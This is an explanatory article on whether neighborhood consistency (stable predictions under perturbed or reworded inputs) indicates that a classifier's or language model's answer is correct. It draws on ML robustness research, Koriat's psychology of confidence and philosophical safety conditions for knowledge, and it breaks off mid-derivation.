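# Neighborhood consistency as a sign that a prediction can be trusted

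## What is neighborhood consistency?

A model's prediction on an input has neighborhood consistency when the model gives the same output on similar inputs. Researchers care about this property because they hypothesize that consistent predictions are correct more often than inconsistent ones. If they are right, a user who cannot check whether an answer is true can use its consistency as evidence. The idea applies to classifiers of images and similar data, and to language models, where a similar input is usually a reworded question with the same correct answer.

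*Consistency Calibration* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two questions, "What is the answer to 5 + 3?" and "What is the result of five plus three?" A model that answers 8 to both is consistent. If it answers 8 to the first and 7 to the second, at least one answer must be wrong, because the questions have the same correct answer.

Measurements show the same contrast as that illustrative pair. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had a language model reword problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and kept only the rewordings that passed two automatic checks of meaning. They ran 13 models with deterministic decoding, so that the same wording always gets the same answer. GPT-4.1 was right under one wording and wrong under another on 7.7% of the problems (11 of 143). For the older GPT-3.5, the figure was 28.3% (41 of 145). These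 figures understate how often the answers changed, because two different wrong numbers both count as "wrong". On an average problem, 91% of GPT-3.5's replies fell in the larger of the right and wrong groups, but only 69% gave its most common answer. Multiple-choice questions allow fewer possible answers, but *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 15% to 30% of questions, averaged over models, drew two or more different choices across six wordings.

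### The definition and its weakness

A classifier is a function f that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Each input is represented as a list of N numbers, and the space of all such lists is the feature space. Some authors use this term for the raw input values, such as the brightness of every pixel, and others for the model's learned internal representation. The definition of neighborhood consistency works for either, but a small change in one may be a large change in the other. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and output the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points where two labels tie for the highest score. The distance d(x, x′) between two points is usually the ordinary straight-line distance. The ε-neighborhood of x is the set of all points within distance ε of x.

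With these in hand the formal statement is short. For a classifier f and a point x, the predictions over an ε-neighborhood of x should equal f(x) for a small enough ε:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Khan and Fu (2024) state this idea in roughly this form in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, and they cite the confidence metric from Jha, Raj and colleagues' *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*.

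This wording is useless as a test of whether to trust a prediction, because almost every prediction passes. If the scores are continuous functions of the input, as they are in ordinary neural networks, and x is not on the boundary, then the top score exceeds the runner-up by some gap γ > 0. By continuity, there is a radius within which every score changes by less than γ/2, so no rival can catch up and the label stays the same. This holds whether or not the label is correct, so a network that calls a dog a cat can also satisfy the definition. Real pixels come in discrete steps, but the problem remains because ε can be smaller than one step, in which case the neighborhood contains only x.

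Because the condition only requires ε to be "small enough", ε can be shrunk until the condition holds. To learn anything from it, we have to measure how large ε can grow before the label changes, or check what happens at a scale chosen in advance.

### Radius and agreement rate

The first repair gives each input a number, the distance to the nearest point with a different label:

r(x) = inf { d(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

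Every neighbor closer than r(x) agrees with x. This radius is hard to compute for a deep network, since one must rule out a change of label in every direction, but one can sometimes compute a guaranteed minimum. Kalita and Singh (2026) give the standard form in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* If the list of scores never changes by more than L per unit of distance, the label cannot change within γ/(√2·L) of x. For large networks, the known values of L tend to be such large overestimates that the guaranteed radius is tiny.

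The other repair fixes the scale and counts. Draw k neighbors x′₁, …, x′ₖ by some fixed recipe, such as random noise of a set strength, and let n be the number on which the model repeats its original answer. The agreement rate is

n/k = (1/k) · Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = f(x)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels match and 0 if they do not. It estimates the probability that a neighbor drawn by that recipe agrees with x. Tao and colleagues write down the same average over neighbors within a fixed radius, and concede that a suitable radius and a suitable distance are hard to find.

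Kalita and Singh compute an agreement rate over six mild alterations of an image, including a brightness change and JPEG compression, and call it label stability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compression moved the images about half as far in pixel space as brightening did (9.3 against 19.1), but it changed 21.7% of the predictions, while brightening changed only 2.8%. An agreement rate therefore means little unless we know how the neighbors were produced, and rates from different methods are not comparable.

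"All neighbors agree" is a much stronger claim than "most sampled neighbors agree", and a perfect score on a sample establishes only the weaker one. If a tenth of the neighborhood disagrees with x, five random neighbors will still all agree with it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The choice of standard also affects how stable a language model looks. Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The model was right on 76.3% of the original questions and right by majority over all wordings on 75.1%, but it was right on every wording for only 58.5%.

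### The linear case

A linear classifier with two labels is simple enough to work out by hand. It computes a score s(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and outputs one label when s(x) is positive and the other when s(x) is negative. Its decision boundary is the flat surface s(x) = 0. The radius r(x) is the distance from x to that surface, m = |s(x)|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

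Now make neighbors by adding Gaussian noise to x, independently in each coordinate, with mean zero and spread (standard deviation) σ. Movement parallel to the boundary cannot change the label. Only the part of the noise that points straight across the boundary counts, and that part is itself Gaussian with spread σ, however many coordinates there are. The label flips exactly when this part exceeds m. Hence

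agreement = Φ(m/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

Such a classifier usually also outputs a confidence, which is a probability for the label it chose. In logistic regression, the most common linear classifier of this kind, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−‖w‖m)). The table compares this confidence with neighborhood consistency, using ‖w‖ = 1/σ to get concrete numbers. The last column gives the chance that five sampled neighbors all agree.

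| Distance to boundary | Agreement Φ(m/σ) | Logistic confidence | Chance that 5 of 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 0.5σ | 69% | 62% | 16% |
| σ | 84% | 73% | 42% |
| 2σ | 98% | 88% | 89% |
| 3σ | 99.9% | 95% | 99% |

Agreement and confidence have different values, but both rise with m and depend on nothing else about the input, so they rank any set of inputs in the same order. Perturbing the input therefore gives no information about which predictions to distrust beyond what a single run of the classifier provides. In practice it does slightly worse, because agreement is estimated from only a few samples. With five samples, an input only half a σ from the boundary still has a 16% chance of perfect agreement.

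The same formula shows that, in a space with many dimensions, most noisy neighbors can keep a label that a much smaller change would flip. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so noise of spread σ in each value has a typical total length of about 55σ. If the image is at m = 2σ, a typical noisy neighbor is about 28 times as far away as the boundary, but 98% of the neighbors keep the label because nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. A high agreement rate under random noise therefore doesn't protect against someone who chooses the direction on purpose, since they could flip the label with a step barely longer than 2σ.

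Tao and colleagues tested a case close to this one. They drew two million training points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds in the plane and trained a small network to tell the clouds apart. They then compared its agreement rate over 100 noisy neighbors with the true probability of each class, calculated from the formulas for the clouds. At the best noise strength, the average error was about 0.3 percentage points. The usual alternative, averaging correctness over points of similar confidence, had an error of 0.57 points at best. The linear case explains why agreement can be this accurate. For two clouds of the same shape and size, the ideal classifier is linear and the true probability is a logistic curve. The agreement rate, Φ(m/σ), stays within about one percentage point of that curve everywhere if σ is near 1.7/‖w‖. But the right σ depends on how much the clouds overlap, which can't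 be determined from a single input. Tao and colleagues also varied the strength of a color distortion on CIFAR-10 photographs. Past a certain strength, accuracy began to fall and the estimates became sharply worse.

So agreement and confidence can rank inputs differently only when the model is more complex. A bent boundary is enough. Suppose one input is at distance σ from a single flat boundary, and another is in the middle of a thin strip with a boundary at distance σ on either side. The first input has an agreement of 84%. The second has an agreement of 68% because noise can push it across either boundary, though a model may well assign both inputs the same confidence. Having three classes is also enough, because confidence then depends on both rival classes, while the distance to the nearest boundary depends on only one.

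Kalita and Singh state the general condition. Let Δ be the change in the list of scores that a perturbation causes. They prove that a label can flip only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

A single run already gives the gap γ, so a perturbation can add information about correctness only if the scores of right and wrong predictions that started with the same scores tend to change by different amounts. In the linear case they cannot, because the distribution of score changes caused by the noise is the same for every x.

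### Confidence, resampling agreement and correctness

A modern network's confidence is typically the softmax probability of its top label, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the scores in one run. In an example from Tao and colleagues, a ResNet-50, a standard image network, assigned probability 0.997 to a wrong label on one CIFAR-10 test image. Temperature scaling, the usual correction, divides all scores by a constant fitted on other data, and it lowered the probability only to 0.903. The agreement rate over perturbed copies of the image was much lower. The example shows that a network can assign a high probability to a label at one point while labeling the surrounding points differently, but one image can't show that agreement is the better guide in general.

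Resampling agreement is easier to mistake for neighborhood consistency, because papers on language models call it self-consistency. Language models normally pick their words with some randomness, so one can ask exactly the same question several times and see how often the same answer returns. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes generating k answers, comparing their meanings in pairs, and taking the average similarity as the score. With the randomness switched off, the model repeats the same answer, so resampling agreement is always perfect. Yet in that setting GPT-3.5 gave conflicting answers to more than a quarter of the reworded problems.

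Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, show that a model can give the same answer in every sample and still be very sensitive to the context around the question. They collected 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 of 30 samples. One asked for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, and the model named Marcelo Viana every time. When the researchers preceded the question with a discussion in which other agents agreed on Jacob Palis, the model switched to Palis. Across all 995 questions, such misleading context cut accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. This figure does not measure neighborhood consistency, because the context pushes the model toward a particular wrong answer, which is a harsher test than rewording the question.

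Neither kind of agreement measures correctness. A classifier that labels every photograph "cat" has a perfect agreement rate and an infinite radius at every point of the feature space, but on ten equally common classes it is right 10% of the time. A network that Kalita and Singh trained on retinal scans kept its label under 91% of the perturbations but was right on only 63% of the scans. Many of its mistakes must have been stable errors, wrong answers that the model keeps giving when the input changes a little.

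Correct answers can also change when a question is rephrased. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, took factual questions from the benchmark SimpleQuestions that a model had answered correctly and gave it one rephrasing of each. GPT-5 lost 9.8% of its correct answers, and the small model Qwen2.5-3B lost 30.4%. They had trained their rephrasing program to find wordings that break answers, so these rates don't represent ordinary rephrasing. Still, a rule of discarding every answer that changes would discard some correct ones.

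### Risk, coverage, AUROC and calibration error

If agreement is at best a fallible sign of correctness, we need to measure how good a sign it is. The practical setting is selective prediction, in which the model may abstain on inputs where it seems unreliable. The model answers when a score, such as the agreement rate, is above a threshold. Otherwise, it passes the question to a person or leaves it open. Selective prediction is evaluated by its coverage, the share of questions answered, and its risk, the error rate on those questions.

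Suppose a model answers ten questions and someone then tries five rephrasings of each, with these invented results:

| Agreement rate | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3/5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A model that answers everything has coverage of 100% and risk of 40%. If it answers only when at least three rephrasings agree, coverage falls to 70% and risk to 29% (2 wrong out of 7). If it requires all five to agree, coverage is 40% and risk is 25%. The remaining error in the top row is a stable error, and no threshold on the agreement rate will remove it without also removing the three right answers in that row.

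Unlike risk and coverage, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Each of the three right answers in the top row ranks above three wrong ones and ties with one, for 3.5 points each. The two in the middle row get 2.5 points each, and the one in the bottom row gets 1. The total is 16.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.69. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

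AUROC depends only on order, so agreement and confidence must have the same AUROC in the linear case, at least with unlimited neighbors. They differed in real image classifiers. Kalita and Singh tested convolutional networks with pre-trained features and a newly trained final layer on four image datasets. Label stability had an average AUROC of 0.700, compared with 0.876 for the top softmax probability. Coarseness probably explains part of the difference. Six perturbations allow only seven possible stability scores, and the networks kept their label more than 89% of the time, so many right and wrong predictions tied at the maximum. But a finer measure might not have done much better. Among images with similar gaps γ, the size of the shift in the network's scores separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. These results are for clean images similar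 to the training data.

Calibration error asks something different of a score, that its values be believable as probabilities. Among answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be right. The usual version, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into M groups by score and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σₘ (Nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|,

where Nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N the number of all answers. In the example the top row has a score of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.75, the middle row 0.6 and 0.67, the bottom row 0.2 and 0.33. Weighted by size, the mismatches add up to 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.16.

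A good AUROC implies little about the calibration error, and vice versa. Halving every agreement rate in the table doesn't change the order of the questions, so the AUROC stays at 0.69, but the calibration error rises to 0.28. Ignoring the rephrasings and giving all ten answers a score of 0.6, the model's overall accuracy, reduces the calibration error to zero but lowers the AUROC to 0.5.

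## Do people who answer consistently tend to be right?

Khan and Fu motivate neighborhood consistency with a comparison to people, whom we expect to give identical answers to two questions with the same meaning. The comparison contains the claims that a rational person ought to answer equivalent questions alike and that a person who does so is more likely to be right. Only the second claim would justify trusting a consistent answer, and it could be false even if rationality requires consistency.

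### Consistency as a norm

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, note general agreement that rational choices should satisfy some basic requirements of consistency, then describe problems in which people systematically violate them. In one problem, students read that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one. Of the 152 students who answered, 72% chose A and 28% chose B.

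A different group of students chose between the same two programs, now described by the number of deaths. Under one program 400 people would die, and the other had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Most of this group took the gamble, reversing the first group's preference. The share choosing the certain outcome was more than 20 percentage points lower than in the first group.

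The experiment shows that many students would probably have chosen differently if they had received the other description. It doesn't show that any particular student was inconsistent, because each saw only one wording. The problem also has no correct answer, since both programs save 200 people on average and a cautious person can reasonably prefer the certain one. The norm only requires the same preference under both descriptions. A student who would choose A under both satisfies it, even though A is no more correct than the gamble.

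Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, describe the modern theory of decision making under risk as a model of an idealized decision maker, not a description of real people. Similarly, in the comparison with a human subject, "We expect identical answers" is reasonable if it means that people should answer identically, but they often don't.

### How agreement among considerations produces confidence

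The psychologist Asher Koriat came to study whether consistent answers tend to be true because of a puzzle about confidence. People usually feel surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, even when they have no obvious way to check. In an early experiment, participants matched words from languages they had never heard of to English words. They were right 53.6% of the time when they called their answer a wild guess, and 65.9% of the time when they thought it reasonably likely to be right.

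Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, explains this with a model of how people respond to a question with two possible answers. One of his questions was whether Judy Garland or Greta Garbo played Dorothy in the original film of *The Wizard of Oz*. Such a question brings considerations to mind, which may be facts, images, hunches or a particular reading of the question. Koriat assumes that each question has a pool of considerations, that people with similar experience largely share this pool, and that every consideration in it favors one answer or the other.

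A person can only retrieve a few considerations at a time. Koriat takes seven as a working figure. People who had to list their reasons gave 3.17 per question on average, but he assumes that many clues are hard to put into words. Each consideration counts as one vote, all votes have the same weight, and the person chooses the answer with more votes. Confidence then depends on how lopsided the vote was. Koriat measures this by

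1 − √(p̂(1 − p̂)),

where p̂ is the share of the sampled considerations that support the chosen answer. The index is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. People don't count votes deliberately, on this account. They notice how much conflict they felt and how long the decision took, and these impressions reflect the balance of the considerations.

The arithmetic of the model shows why confidence usually goes with correctness and when it won't. Suppose 70% of the pool favors the true answer. A random sample of seven then has a majority for the true answer 87% of the time. Samples that favor the true answer also tend to be more one-sided than samples that favor the false one. If only 30% of the pool favors the true answer, everything is reversed:

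| Share of pool favoring the true answer | Chance of answering correctly | Average support behind a right answer | Average support behind a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 87% | 74% | 61% |
| 30% | 13% | 61% | 74% |

In the second row, the person is usually wrong and is more confident when wrong than when right. The mental process is the same in both rows and doesn't involve checking the answer against the truth, so the person can't tell by introspection which row applies.

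### Asking the same question again

The model implies that confidence is a forecast of whether the person would choose the same answer next time. To test this, Koriat reanalyzed data from three women who had each completed 84 word-matching items on 20 occasions, usually on successive days. He had chosen word matching because people are less likely to remember earlier guesses than earlier answers to factual questions.

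Each woman was more confident on items that she answered more consistently, with correlations of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.79. On items where her answer varied, she was slightly more confident on days when she gave her usual answer than on other days (59.6% against 57.7% for one woman, 80.2% against 76.6% for another and 78.4% against 72.8% for the third). Three people are a very small sample, but each gave 1,680 answers and all three showed the same pattern.

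In a larger experiment, 41 people answered the same 105 general-knowledge questions in two sessions. Participants repeated an answer 95% of the time when their confidence in it was above their own median, and 74% of the time when it was below. They were also more likely to repeat an answer if more of the other participants had chosen it. On average, 60% of the others had chosen an answer that a participant later repeated, compared with 50% for an answer that the participant later changed.

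These experiments repeated the question without rewording it, so they measure the human counterpart of resampling agreement and give only indirect evidence about rewording. Koriat counts a particular framing of a problem among the considerations a person may sample, so a new wording could change which considerations come to mind, but none of his repeated-question experiments tested this.

Some questions make people confident whichever answer they choose. Confidence in the popular answer and confidence in the unpopular one rose together, with a correlation of 0.60 across the word-matching items and 0.69 across the general-knowledge questions. The simple version of the model predicts the opposite: questions that produce high confidence in the popular answer should produce low confidence in the unpopular one. Koriat attributes the result to the amount that comes to mind, and adds this to the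 model as another influence on confidence, alongside agreement among considerations.

### Questions that most people get wrong

The popular answer to an ordinary question is usually correct, so confidence could be related to either popularity or correctness. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, separated the two by comparing questions most people got right with questions most people got wrong. He did this in the experiment with 41 participants, for which he had deliberately chosen many deceptive questions.

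Like AUROC, the gamma correlation is calculated from pairs of one right and one wrong answer, here both from the same person. Leaving out ties in confidence, it is the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence, minus the share in which the wrong answer did. Koriat reports that gamma averaged +0.47 on questions that most people got right and −0.24 on questions that most people got wrong. Without ties, these values correspond to an AUROC of about 0.74 and 0.38. So on the questions that most people got wrong, choosing the answers that people felt surest of would have been worse than choosing at random.

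Across all questions, people who chose the majority answer were more confident on average (70.9%) than people who chose the minority answer (64.6%). The pattern was very similar among participants with low and high scores, and it remained after correcting for each person's general level of confidence. It is therefore unlikely to arise just because well-informed people are both more confident and more likely to agree with the majority. Social pressure is also an unlikely explanation, because nobody was told what the others had answered.

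Koriat's example of such an error is the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In his account, whatever brings Sydney to mind as the answer also makes it feel right, and the same process makes people sure that Paris is the capital of France.

The same pattern appears within one person's repeated answers. Koriat (2011), in *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*, showed people pairs of irregular lines or shapes and had them judge five times for each pair which line was longer or which shape had the larger area. People were more confident when they gave their usual answer to a pair than when they gave the other one, even if their usual answer was wrong. Consistency with oneself, like agreement with the crowd, therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer is right.

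The same pattern appears in logic problems. *Confidence judgments in syllogistic reasoning* describes two experiments in which participants evaluated conclusions or drew their own from pairs of premises. Their confidence correlated positively with accuracy on problems where the common response was correct, and negatively where it was incorrect.

Koriat selected these questions to be misleading, so the results don't show how often people face such questions in everyday life. He thinks that most of what comes to mind is sound, because people learn from an environment in which the evidence usually favors the true answer. If so, a consistent answer to a typical question is more likely to be right than wrong. But this depends on which questions are asked and what people have learned, so it has to be established separately for each new kind of question.

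### Repeated guesses and repeated testimony

Numerical guesses let us separate a person's random variation from a steady error. Averaging the guesses of many people often gives a result closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. Steegen and colleagues (2014) describe a 2008 study by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler that found a similar benefit within one person. Someone who guesses twice can do better by averaging the two guesses, if the random errors in them are at least partly independent.

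The reason is simple to write down. Let each guess be the truth plus a constant bias b plus random noise with variance v, and let ρ be the correlation between the noise in the two guesses. The expected squared error is

one guess: b² + v

average of two guesses: b² + v(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging two guesses reduces the noise whenever ρ is below 1, but doesn't change the bias b. The guesses differ only because of the noise, so you can't tell how large b is from how close they are.

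Suppose the true value is 30. Anna's guesses scatter around 40 with a standard deviation of 1, and Ben's scatter around 30 with a standard deviation of 10. Two guesses by Anna typically differ by about 1.4, and two by Ben by about 14, yet a single guess by either of them is typically about 10 away from the truth. A listener who trusted Anna for her consistency would gain nothing on a single guess, and would do worse than someone who averaged several of Ben's guesses.

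Vul and Pashler's result supports the idea that inconsistency is a sign of random error. It doesn't show that people who guess consistently are closer to the truth than people who don't, because that depends on how bias varies from person to person. If everyone's bias were the same size, the person with steadier guesses would be more accurate.

The question matters in practice for eyewitness testimony. Koriat cites a finding that consistency across repeated interrogations is the most frequently reported cue for an eyewitness's credibility. This finding is about how people judge testimony and leaves open whether consistent witnesses are more accurate. Koriat's own experiments, which used word matching, general knowledge, perception and attitudes, don't test that either.

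Judging a detail is also different from judging a witness. If a witness first describes a car as red and later as blue, at least one of the statements is wrong, assuming both refer to the same car, but the rest of the account may still be reliable. Consistent answers can also be wrong, because a witness who misperceived the car's color at the scene can keep calling it red in every interview.

### Reliability and validity

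Psychologists call a measurement reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it gives the right result. Koriat argues that people judge the validity of their answers by a cue to reliability, and that this is why they tend to be overconfident.

He compared the two on 36 general-knowledge questions and 36 line comparisons. Average confidence was higher than accuracy by 12.4 percentage points for the questions and 15.9 points for the lines, but lower than the rate at which people repeated their answers in a second round, by 12.8 and 7.05 points. Together, these gaps mean that people repeated their answers about 25 points more often than they were right on the questions, and about 23 points more often on the lines. The gaps would probably be smaller for a representative set of items, because both experiments deliberately included items that mislead most people.

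Inconsistency limits accuracy. Suppose someone answers the same question many times, and their most common answer makes up 60% of the replies. They can be right at most 60% of the time, since the true answer can't appear more often than the most common one. Someone who always gives the same answer could be right every time or wrong every time. So the human analogy gives good grounds for distrusting an answer that keeps changing. To trust an answer because it stays the same, we also need reason to think that the answers people settle on are usually true.

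Memory makes repetition by people harder to interpret. Someone who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it without thinking about the question again, or may stick to it to avoid appearing inconsistent. Koriat suggests that people may have recalled their earlier answers better on the general-knowledge questions than on the lines, which could explain why the rate of repetition exceeded confidence by more on those questions. A witness interviewed for the third time may be remembering the second interview as much as the event.

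When a language model is queried in separate sessions with no shared record, memory of earlier answers and concern for appearing consistent can't distort its agreement with itself, as they can in people. But the same trained weights produce every reply, so the model can repeat an error it learned in training each time, just as people who have never looked up the capital of Australia may keep answering Sydney.

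## Why would a stable answer be more likely to be correct?

Because a model can repeat an error as steadily as a truth, the case for trusting stable answers needs an argument that errors are usually less stable. The argument has three premises:

1. Nearby inputs have the same correct answer.
2. Wrong answers change more easily than right ones when the input changes a little.
3. The sampled neighbors fairly represent the neighborhood.

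If these hold, agreement among the sampled neighbors raises the probability that the original answer is correct.

Khan and Fu draw on a distinction from linguistics between a sentence's surface form (its words and their order) and its deep structure (roughly its meaning). A rephrasing changes the surface form but keeps the meaning, so the correct answer should stay the same. If the model's answer changes, they infer that its understanding depends on superficial features of the question. Tao and colleagues start from the observation that someone who is sure of an answer tends to keep it when another person voices doubts or alters the question slightly. This connects stability with confidence, but not with correctness.

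### What agreement is worth

Bayes' theorem turns the argument into numbers. Let p be the model's accuracy on questions of this kind. Let a be the probability that a neighbor preserves a right answer, and b the probability that it preserves a wrong one. Suppose also that the neighbors are independent once we know whether the original answer is right. All k neighbors then agree with probability aᵏ if the answer is right and bᵏ if it is wrong, so

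P(right | all k agree) = p·aᵏ / (p·aᵏ + (1 − p)·bᵏ).

The odds are easier to follow. They start at p/(1 − p), and each agreement multiplies them by a/b.

If p = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 (invented numbers), the odds start at 1.5 to 1. Each agreement multiplies them by 1.8, so five agreements multiply them by about 18.9. That raises the odds to about 28 to 1, a probability of 0.97. With a starting accuracy of 0.2, the same five agreements would give a probability of 0.83.

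A disagreement changes the odds more than an agreement does here. Each disagreement multiplies the odds by (1 − a)/(1 − b) = 0.2, which cancels nearly three agreements. If four of the five neighbors agree, the probability that the answer is correct is 0.76. If three agree, it is 0.26, well below the 0.6 we started with. Requiring full agreement would also reject many right answers, because all five neighbors agree with a right answer only 59% of the time. A model that answered only after full agreement would have a risk of about 3%, but a coverage of only 37%.

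Under the formula, full agreement is evidence of correctness whenever a is greater than b, regardless of what the neighbors mean or how anyone chose them. The premises about shared answers and fair sampling matter because they give us a reason to expect a to be greater than b on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

### When the correct answer changes nearby

Unless an input is a borderline case, it has the same correct answer as its neighbors if the neighborhood is small enough. But almost every prediction is stable in a very small neighborhood, so a useful test has to cover a larger one, where the correct answer may change.

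Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, make this precise with an imaginary oracle that gives every input its true label. Human labelers serve as the oracle in experiments. For each input x, ε*(x) is the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label. Beyond that distance, a classifier can keep its answer when it should change it. In one example, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly stable classifiers still label it 3.

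The constant classifier, which labels every photograph "cat", is the extreme case. It still answers "cat" even if someone retouches a photograph of a cat to show a dog.

Accurate networks can have a milder form of this fault, which Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call excessive invariance. They built an image classifier that can also run backward, from its internal numbers to an image. Its error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a standard network. The internal numbers consist of the class scores and a remainder that isn't used to pick the label. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remainder from another and ran the network backward. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. They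 found similar failures in an ordinary network that can't run backward. They attribute the fault to standard training, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using all the evidence that bears on it.

Those changes could be of any size, so they don't show that the problem arises close to an input. Tramèr and colleagues therefore limited the size of the change. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits that came with a mathematical guarantee. For at least 87% of the test images, the classifier would still give the correct original label after any change that moved each pixel's brightness by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

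An algorithm produced 100 altered digits within this limit. The classifier gave 96% of them their original label, but its answers matched people's labels for the altered images only 63% of the time. One of the researchers then altered 50 digits by hand, and agreement with people fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that now showed a different digit.

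Training a network to be stable can make this worse. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to such images than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues found the same with altered digits to which people had given a new label. An undefended network matched people's labels 51% of the time, while five networks designed for robustness matched them between 8% and 27% of the time. Some of the changes were larger than the networks were designed to withstand, but two networks for which the changes were within that limit still scored only 8% and 18%.

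Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect measure of distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A perfect measure would always place inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels. Anyone with such a measure and one labeled example of each class could classify every new input correctly by finding the nearest example. So no general rule for choosing neighbors can guarantee that they share a correct answer unless it already contains the solution to the task.

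Someone had to search for these altered images, whereas the consistency test draws neighbors by a fixed procedure. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' illustrations, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple moves a photograph by a distance of 19 in pixel space, but random noise of the same total size leaves the goldfinch plainly visible. If nearly all sampled neighbors keep the correct answer, the rare exceptions barely affect a and b. This is a good defense of the test for random noise on photographs, but a weaker one for questions, because changing a single word can change a question's meaning.

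Later work has tried to separate the harmless changes from the harmful ones. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) divides the images within a given distance into those that keep the true label and those that change it, so that training can treat them differently. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of attack when a network is trained on both together. It also reports that the earlier algorithm for generating altered images did not label them correctly, and uses human labels instead. Both approaches still need a way to tell when the true label has changed.

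### Staying the same and staying true

Philosophers who study knowledge have a similar concern about beliefs that are true only by luck. Some of them require a belief to be safe, which means roughly that the person could not easily have held it falsely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares three versions:

- Ernest Sosa's condition is that if the person were to believe the proposition, it would be true.
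- Duncan Pritchard considers nearby possible worlds, meaning ways things could easily have gone, in which the person forms the belief in the same way. The belief must be true in most of them and in all of the very closest.
- Timothy Williamson allows no false belief in any sufficiently similar case.

Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock shows how safety differs from consistency. Someone looks at a clock at noon, not knowing that it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, and correctly concludes that it is noon. Had she looked a few minutes earlier or later, she would have reached the same conclusion and been wrong, so her answer is consistent across nearby times but not safe. With a working clock, her answer would have changed from minute to minute and stayed correct.

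For a classifier f, let o(x) be the correct answer to input x. The two requirements on the neighbors x′ of x are

consistency: f(x′) = f(x)

safety: f(x′) = o(x′).

Consistency and safety coincide if all the neighbors have the same correct answer and f(x) is that answer. If the correct answer varies among the neighbors, a classifier can be consistent without being safe. An excessively invariant classifier, for example, keeps its answer even when the correct answer changes. If all the neighbors have the same correct answer but f(x) is wrong, a perfectly consistent classifier is wrong on the whole neighborhood.

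Arithmetic needs a further refinement, because 5 + 3 = 8 is true in every possible world, so even a lucky guess of 8 could not have been a false belief that 5 + 3 = 8. Pritchard suggests also asking whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief in some other proposition. One of Williamson's formulations similarly covers close propositions that the person believes on a close basis. We could apply this to a model by also asking it for 5 + 4 and requiring the answer 9. An agreement rate can't use that question, because it would count the correct answer, 9, as a disagreement with 8.

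Safety theorists also have trouble defining which cases are close. Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, points out that Williamson does not mean to define similarity independently of knowledge, so we have to use our understanding of knowledge to judge whether a case of error is similar enough to matter. This is much the same difficulty as in Tramèr and colleagues' result about distances, since a measure of closeness that always gives the right verdict must already contain the answers.

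Bogardus argues that a person can know something without believing it safely. Even if he is right, a safe answer is still true. But we can't check whether an answer is safe without knowing the correct answers. We can check consistency without them, and conflicting answers to equivalent questions at least show that safety has failed.

### Why errors might be less stable

For questions with two possible answers, we can derive when right answers are more stable than wrong ones. Suppose that all wordings of a question have the same correct answer, and that the original wording and its neighbor are independent random draws from these wordings. Let q be the share of wordings on which the model is right. If the original answer is right, the neighbor preserves it with probability q. Since questions with a high q contribute more of the right answers, averaging over questions gives

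a = E[q²]/E[q] and b = E[(1 − q)²]/E[1 − q],

where E means the average over questions. Writing μ for the average of q, which is the model's accuracy, and v for the variance of q between questions, the difference simplifies to

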